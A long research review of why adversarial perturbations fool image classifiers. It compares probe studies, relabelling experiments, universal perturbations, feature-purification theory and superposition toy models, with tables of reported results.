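In 2022 measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some attacked images stayed near the activations of their correct class in every hidden layer, including the last. Results varied with the norm used to limit the attack. Attacked images also mixed with ordinary test images, unlike "rubbish" inputs, which look like nothing to a person but get a confident label.

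This is possible even though only one linear layer remains between these activations and the class scores, because distance counts all directions equally, while the label depends on very few of them. Suppose an image's activations lie 2 units from the boundary with a rival class, and the nearest images of that class are 10 units away. A change of 2.1 units straight towards the boundary flips the label but leaves the image much closer to where it started than to any image of the rival class. In such a case, the label can change without a large amount of added activity or the loss of most of the clean pattern.

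Probes can also test for simpler properties than the class. In a small set of experiments on a fruit and vegetable classifier built from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, researchers attacked an image of a lemon until the classifier labelled it a tomato. In the last layer, the probe for an oval shape gradually stopped responding and the probe for a sphere began to respond. The sphere probe's response did not change in the first or middle layer. When the target was a banana, the response of the probe for yellow stayed the same throughout, presumably because lemons and bananas are both yellow.

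The last layer therefore showed both a lost feature and an added one, much like the panda's ear and the monkey's eye. The lack of change in earlier layers is less informative, because the sphere probes seemed to work properly only in later layers, even on clean images. The researchers were also unsure whether their probes measured the intended concepts, and suspected that "sphere" might appear late because of how they had labelled the images.

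### From "readable" to "not erased"

A probe may succeed even if the attack changed the clean signal, for at least three reasons.

The probe may use information that the network doesn't. Many photographs of ships contain blue water, so a probe might recognise ships from the water while the later layers rely on the shape of the hull. If an attack removes the hull signal but leaves the water signal, the probe still outputs "ship" and so doesn't detect that the signal the network relied on is gone.

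A weakened signal can also be readable. If a probe's margin falls from 5 to 1, it has lost 80% of its evidence but still classifies the image correctly. If this happened to every image, accuracy would stay at 100%, and the loss would appear in a curve of the average margin but not in the accuracy curve.

A probe may also stay accurate only because the attack didn't target it. This is probably the most serious problem, since accuracy dropped to zero whenever Fort and Lakshminarayanan did attack a probe. When a perturbation has only a small component along one direction out of 200,000, we learn little about the others.

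A more expressive probe doesn't solve these problems. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about how expressive a probe should be. Some prefer the simplest possible probe, so that its success reflects the layer and not the probe's own computation. Others prefer the most expressive one, because a weak probe underestimates the information present. An expressive probe would be better at finding traces of the original class, but the network would be even less likely to use those traces.

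Retraining the probe on attacked images has a different drawback. An untargeted attacker computes the perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal that label. Menn and colleagues found a faint negative of the original object in averaged perturbations. A retrained probe could learn to recognise this negative and get the class right even if no other trace of the class remained.

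There is some evidence that networks use part of the original image's information that survives an attack. Ganeshan and colleagues report that under standard attacks, the network either predicts a class similar in meaning to the original or keeps a comparatively high probability for the original label. They attribute this to the clean information left in the deep features.

The probe results show that an attack can change the label without first destroying the class information that a linear probe can read from the middle layers. This rules out a version of the disruption account in which the attack must break up the whole clean pattern early on. The attack could still disrupt a few features that the later layers depend on, or start disrupting the pattern near the end of the network.

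### Larger models

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, which takes an image and produces text. They attacked 200 photographs, with a budget of 16 levels, to make the model describe each one as "A coconut." They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to earlier activations, to record where "coconut" ranked among 152,064 possible tokens. A negative number in the table means the attack moved the word closer to the top.

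| Outcome of the attack | Change in rank where the image enters the language model | Change in rank at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| "Coconut" appeared in the description (38 images) | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| The image encoder moved towards the target, but "coconut" did not appear (9 images) | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| The image encoder resisted (50 of 153 images) | −3,619 | +1,580 |

Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupts all images by a comparable amount and that the language model then amplifies the corruption for some images and suppresses it for others. The reversal in the last row fits this conclusion, but the rest of the results fit it less well. The shift was already 58% larger for the successful attacks when the image entered the language model, and for those images it became smaller by the last layer.

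They also trained a probe at the point of entry to predict which attacks would succeed. Its AUC on attacked images was 0.858, but they warn that this is partly circular because they defined success using a loss computed from the same activations. I am cautious about the measurements in general because "coconut" ranked 3,488th after the word "A" for all 200 photographs, with and without the attack. They call this an architectural constant, but a simpler possibility is that the image never reached that calculation.

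Arokiaraj and colleagues tracked the target word, not the original object, so their study doesn't repeat the class probes on a larger model. *Line of Sight* (2025) doesn't repeat them either, but it describes how attacks change activations. Its PGD attacks on a vision-language model usually changed hundreds of sparse-autoencoder features, and those that changed most looked random and had no direct connection to the target class. A perturbation that worked with one prompt often failed with another. This suggests that the image's original content was still available to the model and that the attack had interfered only with the computation for one prompt.

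## Whether the added activity is real evidence for the wrong class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the perturbation contains patterns that really do predict the wrong class, whereas the overpowering and disruption accounts both treat it as noise. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses any pattern that helps, including ones too faint for a person to notice. If a faint texture usually accompanies cats, it is as good a sign of a cat as ears or a tail. An attacker who adds that texture to a picture of a dog gives the classifier evidence that was reliable on the training images.

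### Useful features that a small change can reverse

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, which is broader than a direction in a layer's activations. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they define their terms for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

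E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the correct class on average in clean images, but the worst perturbations make its average agreement negative. Suppose a feature's average agreement is 0.6 on clean images. If the attacker can shift the feature by at most 0.2, the agreement falls to 0.4 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 1, the agreement falls to −0.4 and the feature points to the wrong class.

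The definition also covers less meaningful features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that combining a robust feature with a useless, easily changed one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. An attack on such a feature would change only the useless part, which is noise in the ordinary sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept this point about the definition but argue that their main experiment could not have worked if the features were all like this.

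### Training a new network on relabelled images

They first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training image, they picked a target class, ran 100 steps of targeted PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make the network predict that class, and relabeled the perturbed image as that class. In one version they picked the targets at random, so a picture of a dog could get any of the ten labels. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every cat "deer". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on clean images with the correct labels.

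They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs of animals into nine groups, with a budget of 3.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet results, because guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58% unless the test set was balanced.

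With fixed targets, a network that learned from the visible objects would label a clean dog a "frog" and score close to zero. The new network gave clean images their true class 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from something in the perturbations that also occurs in clean photographs of the target class. If the perturbations had merely exploited quirks of the first network, learning from them would not have helped the new one classify clean images. The new network gave clean images the next class in the list, as the visible objects would have taught it to do, only 16.2% of the time, so the faint patterns influenced it more than the visible ones did.

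As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which rarely changes its answer in response to such small changes. The new network's accuracy then fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. With fixed targets, it mostly learned the visible objects and gave the next class in the list 65.5% of the time.

The random version is also good evidence that a targeted attack adds something. The new label had no connection with the original class, so the new network could not have learned which label to give from the weakening of the original class. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Gebhart and colleagues that attacks add no target-class structure. But the experiment doesn't measure hidden layers, so the attack may have weakened the original class as well. Any rival explanation of adversarial examples, including the one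 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, has to account for the same result.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training images. To replace each image, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same last-hidden-layer activations as the original. A network trained in the ordinary way on about 50,000 of these images kept 48.2% accuracy under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the original images. Adversarial training still did much better, at 82.5%. The benefit may depend on the training method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that networks trained on robust features without labels remained largely vulnerable.

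### Objections and replies

In the random version, the new network might have learned from faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by only 0.1. That is too little to reverse the feature, but the attack can raise it whenever the new label is "cat" and lower it whenever the new label is "dog". Because the new labels are random, this small shift is the feature's only correlation with them, and a network can learn from it.

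In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested this by training a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images, and with fixed targets it reached 6.81%. Goh calls the first figure a weak lower bound, since better robust features might recover more. He compares it with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. He found no leakage in the fixed version and considered it plausible that non-robust features produced most of its accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the fixed version partly to address leakage. It is therefore the better evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

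A new network can also learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data and kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labeled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% on the clean test set. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing and trained a second network on them. The second network classified 91% of real digits correctly, although it had never been trained on one. He concluded that training on such labels is a form of model distillation, because the labels carry information about the first network.

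Engstrom and colleagues reply that their result holds across different architectures, so the new network can't be recovering the old one's weights. They argue that it must be learning the same features, and that these must be useful on clean images for the network to do well there. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that useful patterns exist. But Wallace's experiment shows that the 43.7% figure also depends on how easily one network can learn from another's answers, so it doesn't measure how much evidence a perturbation contains.

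The objection that matters most for the two accounts comes from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built perturbations that fool one network f but not ten others trained for the same task. At each step, his attack lowers

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes f towards predicting the target class t, and the second keeps the ten other networks fᵢ predicting the true class y. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets.

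| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a fresh network | Relabelling: true class on clean images | Relabelling: next class in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations changed almost every label, but a new network learned nothing useful about the target class from them. So an attack can succeed without adding evidence that other networks would recognise. The low accuracy may be partly due to the second term, which also rewards the attack for strengthening the true class and would therefore make the visible object easier to learn.

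The table also weakens a claim in the replies that new networks rely more on the non-robust patterns than on the visible ones. This was true in the original experiment, but under Nakkiran's L∞ version of PGD the result was 40.4% for the visible objects and 23.7% for the non-robust patterns. He used larger budgets and only 10 steps, so the result seems to depend on the attack's settings.

Nakkiran also constructed a task in which the images themselves don't make a classifier vulnerable to small changes. Every image is almost entirely black (−1) or almost entirely white (+1), and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 that had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost all test images after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network had still been robust after one pass through the training data, so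 the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels later.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's attack supports their explanation of transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool others. In the original paper, they trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The first network's perturbations more often fooled the architectures that learned more from those images. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since networks learn nothing from them and they hardly transfer.

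Whether a pattern counts as real evidence may also depend on how the model is trained. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were useful in ordinary supervised training but much less useful in three methods that learn without labels: contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models. Robust features worked well across all of them. They therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

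People can sometimes detect these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and chose which label a computer would give. They picked the computer's label well above chance for most of the images. Picking from a short list is easier than noticing a pattern unprompted, so this doesn't mean that people would see the target class without the list.

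### Perturbations that work on many images

A universal perturbation can't rely on the details of one image, so it is a natural place to look for a signal with a meaning of its own. For their 2020 comparison of an image a, a perturbation b and their sum c, Zhang and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between a VGG19 network's 1,000 class scores for the sum and its scores for each part:

r = cov(L_a, L_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

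Here L_a and L_c are the lists of class scores, cov is their covariance, and σ_a and σ_c are their standard deviations. The first test of the method used 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of those cases.

After random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to an image, the classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with its scores for the original image. With a universal perturbation that targeted "sea lion", the scores for the combined input had a correlation of nearly zero with those for the image alone and a high correlation with those for the perturbation alone. The perturbation was less dominant when the attack had no target class. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the perturbation contains the features and the image behaves like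 noise. They used this idea to compute targeted universal perturbations from unrelated photographs, without the network's original training data.

The near-zero correlation fits the overpowering account but doesn't show that the image's signal survived. If the two sets of scores simply added up, a correlation of 0.1 with the image would require the perturbation's scores to vary about ten times as much as the image's. If they vary less than that, the network must also have lost part of its response to the image. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that the perturbation corrupts the image's features until the network can't recognise them.

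With perturbations made for one image, the class scores followed the image more closely. This need not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, because a correlation over 1,000 scores can stay high even when one score changes a lot. Suppose the clean scores have a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises the score of one average-scoring class by 10 and changes nothing else. The correlation with the clean scores is still about 0.95, although the raised class may now win. Also, the new network in the relabelling experiment was always trained on the perturbation together with its image, so it could learn patterns that appear only when the two are combined.

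In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that a new network learned less from universal perturbations than from targeted PGD perturbations, each made for one image, although we might expect it to learn more if universal perturbations have a meaning of their own. They tested this on ten groups of ImageNet classes.

The universal perturbations were easier for people to interpret. When magnified, they contained shapes like the heads of dogs and cats and the outlines of cars. Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches from each and tested them separately. The patches that fooled the network most often also looked most like the target class. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when they shifted them sideways or up and down, while the effect of perturbations made for one image fell to chance after a shift of more than eight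 pixels.

Yet in the relabelling experiment with random targets, universal perturbations gave the new network an accuracy of only 23.2% on clean images, compared with 74.5% for perturbations made for a single image. When Park and colleagues varied the number of images that each perturbation had to fool, the network's accuracy was between 57% and 62% for two, four or eight images, but fell to 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256.

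They conclude that universal perturbations make less use of non-robust features. Repetition could explain part of the drop. If the same pattern appears in many training images, the new network can memorise that pattern instead of learning anything more general about the class. But universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks, and that test involves no retraining, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation.

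### Small mixtures of many features

None of these experiments explains how a network comes to respond to such faint patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer a theory for a simple kind of data, in which every image combines a few patterns from a large set:

x = z₁m₁ + z₂m₂ + … + noise

Each m is a pattern, and most of the strengths z are zero in any one image. The label depends on a weighted sum of all the strengths. At each training step, gradient descent moves a unit's weights in the direction that best matches the labels on average over many images, and this direction includes a little of almost every pattern. A unit therefore ends up with one main pattern plus a small "dense mixture" of the others.

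The mixture hardly matters on clean images because each contains so few patterns. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns at right angles to one another, and an image of length 1 contains 25 of them at strength 0.2. A mixture of length 1 contains each pattern at strength 0.01. The image's response along the mixture is at most

25 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.05

An attacker can instead add 0.001 of every pattern. The perturbation has a length of only 0.1, but its response along the mixture is

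10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1

This is twice the largest response the clean image could produce, even though no pattern changed by more than 0.5% of its usual strength. The attacker's small changes add up across many patterns, much as they add up across pixels in the effect Goodfellow and colleagues described.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that two-layer ReLU networks trained on such data classify clean images almost perfectly but are almost completely vulnerable to small perturbations. The cause isn't overfitting, since more training data doesn't help, or feature interference, since the patterns in the theory don't overlap. Adversarial training keeps most of each unit's weights and removes the mixture. The network can then use ReLU thresholds to ignore the many weak signals, which a linear classifier can't do.

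Under this theory, the added activity would be weak evidence for the wrong class. Training builds the mixture from directions that match the labels, so the mixture should weakly predict the class on clean images, much like a non-robust feature. The attack makes this activity far stronger than any natural image would.

The proof covers only two-layer networks, but Allen-Zhu and Li also examined AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and found weight changes that fit the theory. Microsoft Research describes the finding as very provisional, since natural images have a much richer structure than a sparse sum of patterns. It also reports that perturbations against ordinary networks look like random noise, as the theory predicts, while those against adversarially trained networks look more like recognisable objects.

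### Which attacks add meaningful evidence

Targeted universal perturbations best fit the idea that a meaningful signal overpowers the image. The attacked network recognises them without the image, people can partly recognise them too, and they largely determine the class scores. Targeted PGD on a single image fits less directly. It adds patterns that help new networks learn to classify clean images, but the attacked network barely recognises the perturbation on its own.

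The evidence is much weaker for untargeted attacks, because the relabelling experiments used only targeted ones. Universal perturbations may be a partial exception, because Park and colleagues note that even untargeted ones usually push most images towards the same class. For a single image, an untargeted attack could succeed mainly by weakening the true class. The faint negatives that Menn and colleagues found suggest that this often happens.

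Nakkiran's perturbations don't fit the view that the added activity is real evidence for the wrong class, because they carry almost no evidence usable by another network. They could still overpower the image with activity that favors the wrong class only in the attacked network, or they could disrupt that network's response to the true class. His experiments measured labels rather than activations, so they leave both possibilities open.

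## Interference between overlapping features in small models

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one network without adding evidence that other networks could use. Feature interference is one possible explanation. If a network represents features in overlapping directions, an attacker can change how strongly one feature registers by changing unrelated features. The same perturbation may not fool a second network whose features overlap differently. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on small models in which they know every feature in advance.

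### More features than dimensions

A layer with d units can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer represents more than d features, so some of their directions must overlap. If features i and j have overlapping directions vᵢ and vⱼ, feature i with strength aᵢ adds aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) to the reading of feature j, even if feature j is absent from the image. Stevinson and colleagues use the term "superposition" only if a decoder can still approximately recover the strength of each feature.

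Suppose a layer of two units represents five features whose directions form a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in some of the small models they trained for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each direction overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A ReLU replaces the negative readings with zero. Adding a fixed bias of −0.31 before the ReLU also removes the two false readings of 0.31, but it reduces the true reading to 0.69. The trained models made up for such losses by adjusting the lengths of their feature directions.

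The bias works as long as few features are active at once. If both neighbours of feature 1 are active at strength 1, they add 0.62 to its reading, and 0.31 remains after the bias even though feature 1 is absent. When features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, such combinations are rare in the training data and add little to the model's loss. Gorton and Lewis compare this with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements. Its guarantees hold with high probability for random inputs, but not for inputs chosen by an adversary.

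### A hundred small overlaps

An attacker can also overcome the bias with many tiny changes instead of two large ones. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features, and the attacker can change each feature's strength by up to 0.05.

| Change | Effect on the target's reading |
|---|---|
| Raise the target feature itself | 0.05 |
| Raise the target and all 100 others | 0.05 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.55 |
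| Change the 100 others with random signs | Typically about 0.05, up or down |

With a bias of −0.3, the target outputs 0 on an ordinary image in which two of the other features are active at strength 1, because they add only 0.2. On an image in which all 101 features are absent, the coordinated change raises the target's output to 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.25, although no single feature changes by more than 0.05.

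This can happen when a layer has only one more feature than it has dimensions. If the 100 other directions are at right angles to one another, they fill a layer of 100 units. A target with a component of 0.1 along each of them has a length of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, so it fits in the same layer.

The advantage is much smaller under an L2 budget. If the attacker's changes to all the features may have a total length of r, the best choice is proportional to each feature's effect on the target: 1 for the target itself and 0.1 for each of the others. The reading then moves by

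r√(1 + 100 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.41r

compared with r for a direct change. Coordination thus multiplies the effect by 11 under one norm and by 1.41 under the other. Both figures also assume that the attacker can set every feature's strength freely. A real attacker controls pixels, and earlier layers may not allow every combination.

The L2 figure has a simple connection to a measure that Elhage and colleagues call a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. For directions of length 1, it is

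Dᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that overlaps with nothing has D = 1, and the target above has D = 1/2. The best L2 attack moves the reading by r/√D. If four features share each dimension evenly, D is 1/4 and the attack is only twice as effective as it would be without any overlap.

### Vulnerability in a model that copies its input

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues receives a list x of feature strengths, compresses it into a smaller number of hidden units, and tries to reproduce the list:

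h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Column Wᵢ of the weight matrix is the direction of feature i, so the experimenters know all the directions and can measure their overlaps. As sparsity rises, the trained model represents more features per hidden unit.

Without superposition, the first row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so the first output depends only on the first input. With superposition, the row becomes something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and each ε gives an attacker another way to change the output. Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations with an L2 length of 10% of the average input's length. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs because the ReLUs were inactive 99% of the time and passed no gradient. The researchers therefore computed the best attack on each output directly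 from WᵀW and kept the most damaging one.

Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This roughly matches the formula for D. The model's loss is the squared error, so a reading that moves by r/√D adds an error of r²/D, where 1/D is the number of features sharing the dimension. Elhage and colleagues also note that unlimited training data may not help, since superposition is the best solution for sparse data of this kind. They were hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

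In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. With the original attack, vulnerability and features per dimension correlated at about 0.99. For their main results, they added a little noise to the input to get around the silent ReLUs, then took a single gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, apart from one clear dip.

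The dip occurred where the models had arranged their features in antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are harder to exploit than others with the same amount of superposition. The formula for D doesn't predict this difference, because each feature in an antipodal pair has D = 1/2, the same as the target in the example with 100 overlaps. One possible reason is that an active feature makes the input to the opposite feature's ReLU negative. That ReLU then outputs zero, and a single gradient step can't make use of it. Whatever the reason, the number of features per dimension isn't enough to predict how vulnerable a model is.

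Two things limit these experiments as evidence about image classifiers. The models copy their inputs, so they have no classes, margins or labels, and "vulnerability" means extra reconstruction error compared with a model without superposition. The experimenters also controlled superposition only indirectly, by changing the sparsity of the data, which also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge the second problem but argue that it should work against their result, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to attack.

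### What adversarial training removes

If overlaps make a model vulnerable, training it on attacked inputs should reduce them. Elhage and colleagues tried this briefly and found that superposition fell. To eliminate it completely, they needed attacks 80% as long as the input, which are too large to count as small perturbations.

Gorton and Lewis adversarially trained models on equal parts clean and attacked inputs, with each attack's size set to 10% of the input's length. At the same sparsity, these models represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones and were less vulnerable. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the average overlap between different features was about half as large in the adversarially trained model. An attacked input activated many overlapping features in the ordinary model, but in the adversarially trained one it activated about as few as a clean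 input did. Adversarially trained models were also often less vulnerable than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the training must improve something else too, perhaps the arrangement of the features.

Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition controls robustness and that robustness controls superposition. The second conclusion calls for some caution because adversarial training changed both quantities, which doesn't show that one change caused the other.

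In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarially trained models have less superposition because they stop representing non-robust features. The experiments use the same 100 features and 20 hidden units, and a feature counts as dropped if its column in W has a length below 0.01. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, from 0.78 to 0.90. Elimadi chose this range because the difference was consistent there.

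To find out which features the models dropped, Elimadi multiplied the strengths of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, and called the 70 weakened features non-robust. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, while ordinary training removed none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

The experiment's design makes this striking match likely. With these data, an attack of 10% of the average input length has a length of roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack can therefore be several times larger than any weak feature, and the model loses little by giving up such features. Ilyas and colleagues defined a non-robust feature as one that predicts the class until an attacker reverses it, but this model has no classes. Elimadi acknowledges that the experiment only approximates their definition.

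Elimadi also reports that dropped features had more harmful interference than the ones the model kept. This result is harder to interpret because the paper's formula compares the 20 hidden units with one another instead of the 100 features. A dropped feature's vector also has almost no length, so its direction may be little more than a leftover from training.

Other evidence contradicts the idea that robustness always requires less superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features in a layer with a sparse autoencoder. They calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and then

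F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

which they call the number of effective features. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives their measure of superposition, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the known value in toy models.

When Bereska and colleagues measured F in classifiers for handwritten digits and clothing, and in a ResNet-18, adversarial training didn't always lower it. On simple tasks with plenty of capacity, the effective number of features rose as the networks became more robust. On complex tasks, or with little capacity, it fell. The toy model of Gorton and Lewis also has little capacity, with 20 units for 100 features, so the two sets of results may well be compatible. F also measures how evenly activity is spread over the autoencoder's features, not how much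 their directions overlap, so a network with spare units could increase F without creating much interference.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues built a toy model that classifies, so it bears more directly on why a label flips. Its input contains one or more pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the input into m hidden units, where m is smaller than k, and computes k class scores from them. Both steps are linear, and the trained models classify more than 95% of clean inputs correctly.

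The experimenters can recompute the correct label after any perturbation. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct label. With real photographs, researchers have to assume that a small perturbation doesn't change the correct label.

If Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and w_c is the direction from which the network reads class c, a perturbation δ raises the score of class k relative to class j by

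(w_k − w_j) · Wₑδ

For a fixed L2 length, this is largest when δ is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j). In the trained models, the direction in which the network writes the evidence for a class is close to the direction from which it reads that class. So the best attack changes the input for each class i in proportion to

wᵢ · (w_k − w_j)

If class i is at right angles to both j and k, the attack does not affect it. If class i overlaps with them unequally, the attack changes it too, even though it is neither the correct class nor the target.

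Stevinson and colleagues give an example in which two units represent three classes, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The third direction overlaps positively with the first and negatively with the second. To use invented numbers, suppose an input contains evidence of 0.30 for class 2 and none for the other classes, and an attacker wants the answer "class 1" with a perturbation of length 0.2. The best perturbation adds 0.10 to class 1, subtracts 0.10 from class 2 and adds 0.14 to class 3.

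| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the clean input | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Network's scores for it | 0 | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| Evidence in the attacked input | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Network's scores for it | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the network now outputs "class 1". The added evidence for class 3 raised class 1's score by 0.10 and lowered class 2's by the same amount. Without this interference, the scores would have matched the evidence and the output would have stayed correct.

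In this example, the network's score for class 1 rises by 0.20 and its score for class 2 falls by 0.20, so the overpowering account and the disruption account each describe half of what happened. The two changes are equal in size whenever the class directions have equal lengths and the attack moves the hidden activations along w_k − w_j, where k is the target class and j is the original class. An attacker with a different objective could change the two scores by different amounts.

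The third direction could also be (0.71, 0.71). The network would still represent three classes with two units, but class 3 would overlap equally with the other two, and the best attack from class 2 to class 1 would leave class 3 unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these two arrangements that the attack depends on how the features overlap, not only on how strongly the network compresses them.

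They then measured the cosine between PGD's perturbations and this predicted optimum.

| Classes | Hidden units | PGD and the predicted optimum | Random direction and the predicted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

Adding biases and a ReLU to the class scores gave the same cosines in the two larger settings. Attacks that don't use gradients agreed less closely with the prediction. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from trial changes, reached a cosine of 0.79 with 90 classes, and Square Attack, a random search guided by the class scores, reached 0.55.

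An independent replication in 2026 found cosines of 1.00 in all three settings. The researchers believe their values are higher because they let PGD continue to the best perturbation it could find, while the original experiment stopped at the first change of label. They also tested random perturbations that happened to succeed, which had cosines of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 with the prediction in the three settings. Comparing the prediction with arbitrary random directions therefore exaggerates the contrast, especially in the smallest model.

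The high cosines confirm the formula, but they are weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, so PGD should find that direction whether or not the features overlap. In the replication, attacks on a network with as many hidden units as classes still matched the predicted optimum but failed to change the label.

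### Changing the amount of superposition

A better test is to vary the amount of superposition and measure how accuracy under attack changes. Stevinson and colleagues trained models with two and five hidden units and increased the number of classes. The table gives their results and the replication's, as the percentage of inputs still classified correctly under perturbations of length 0.2.

| Classes per hidden unit | 2 units, original | 2 units, replication | 5 units, original | 5 units, replication |
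|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

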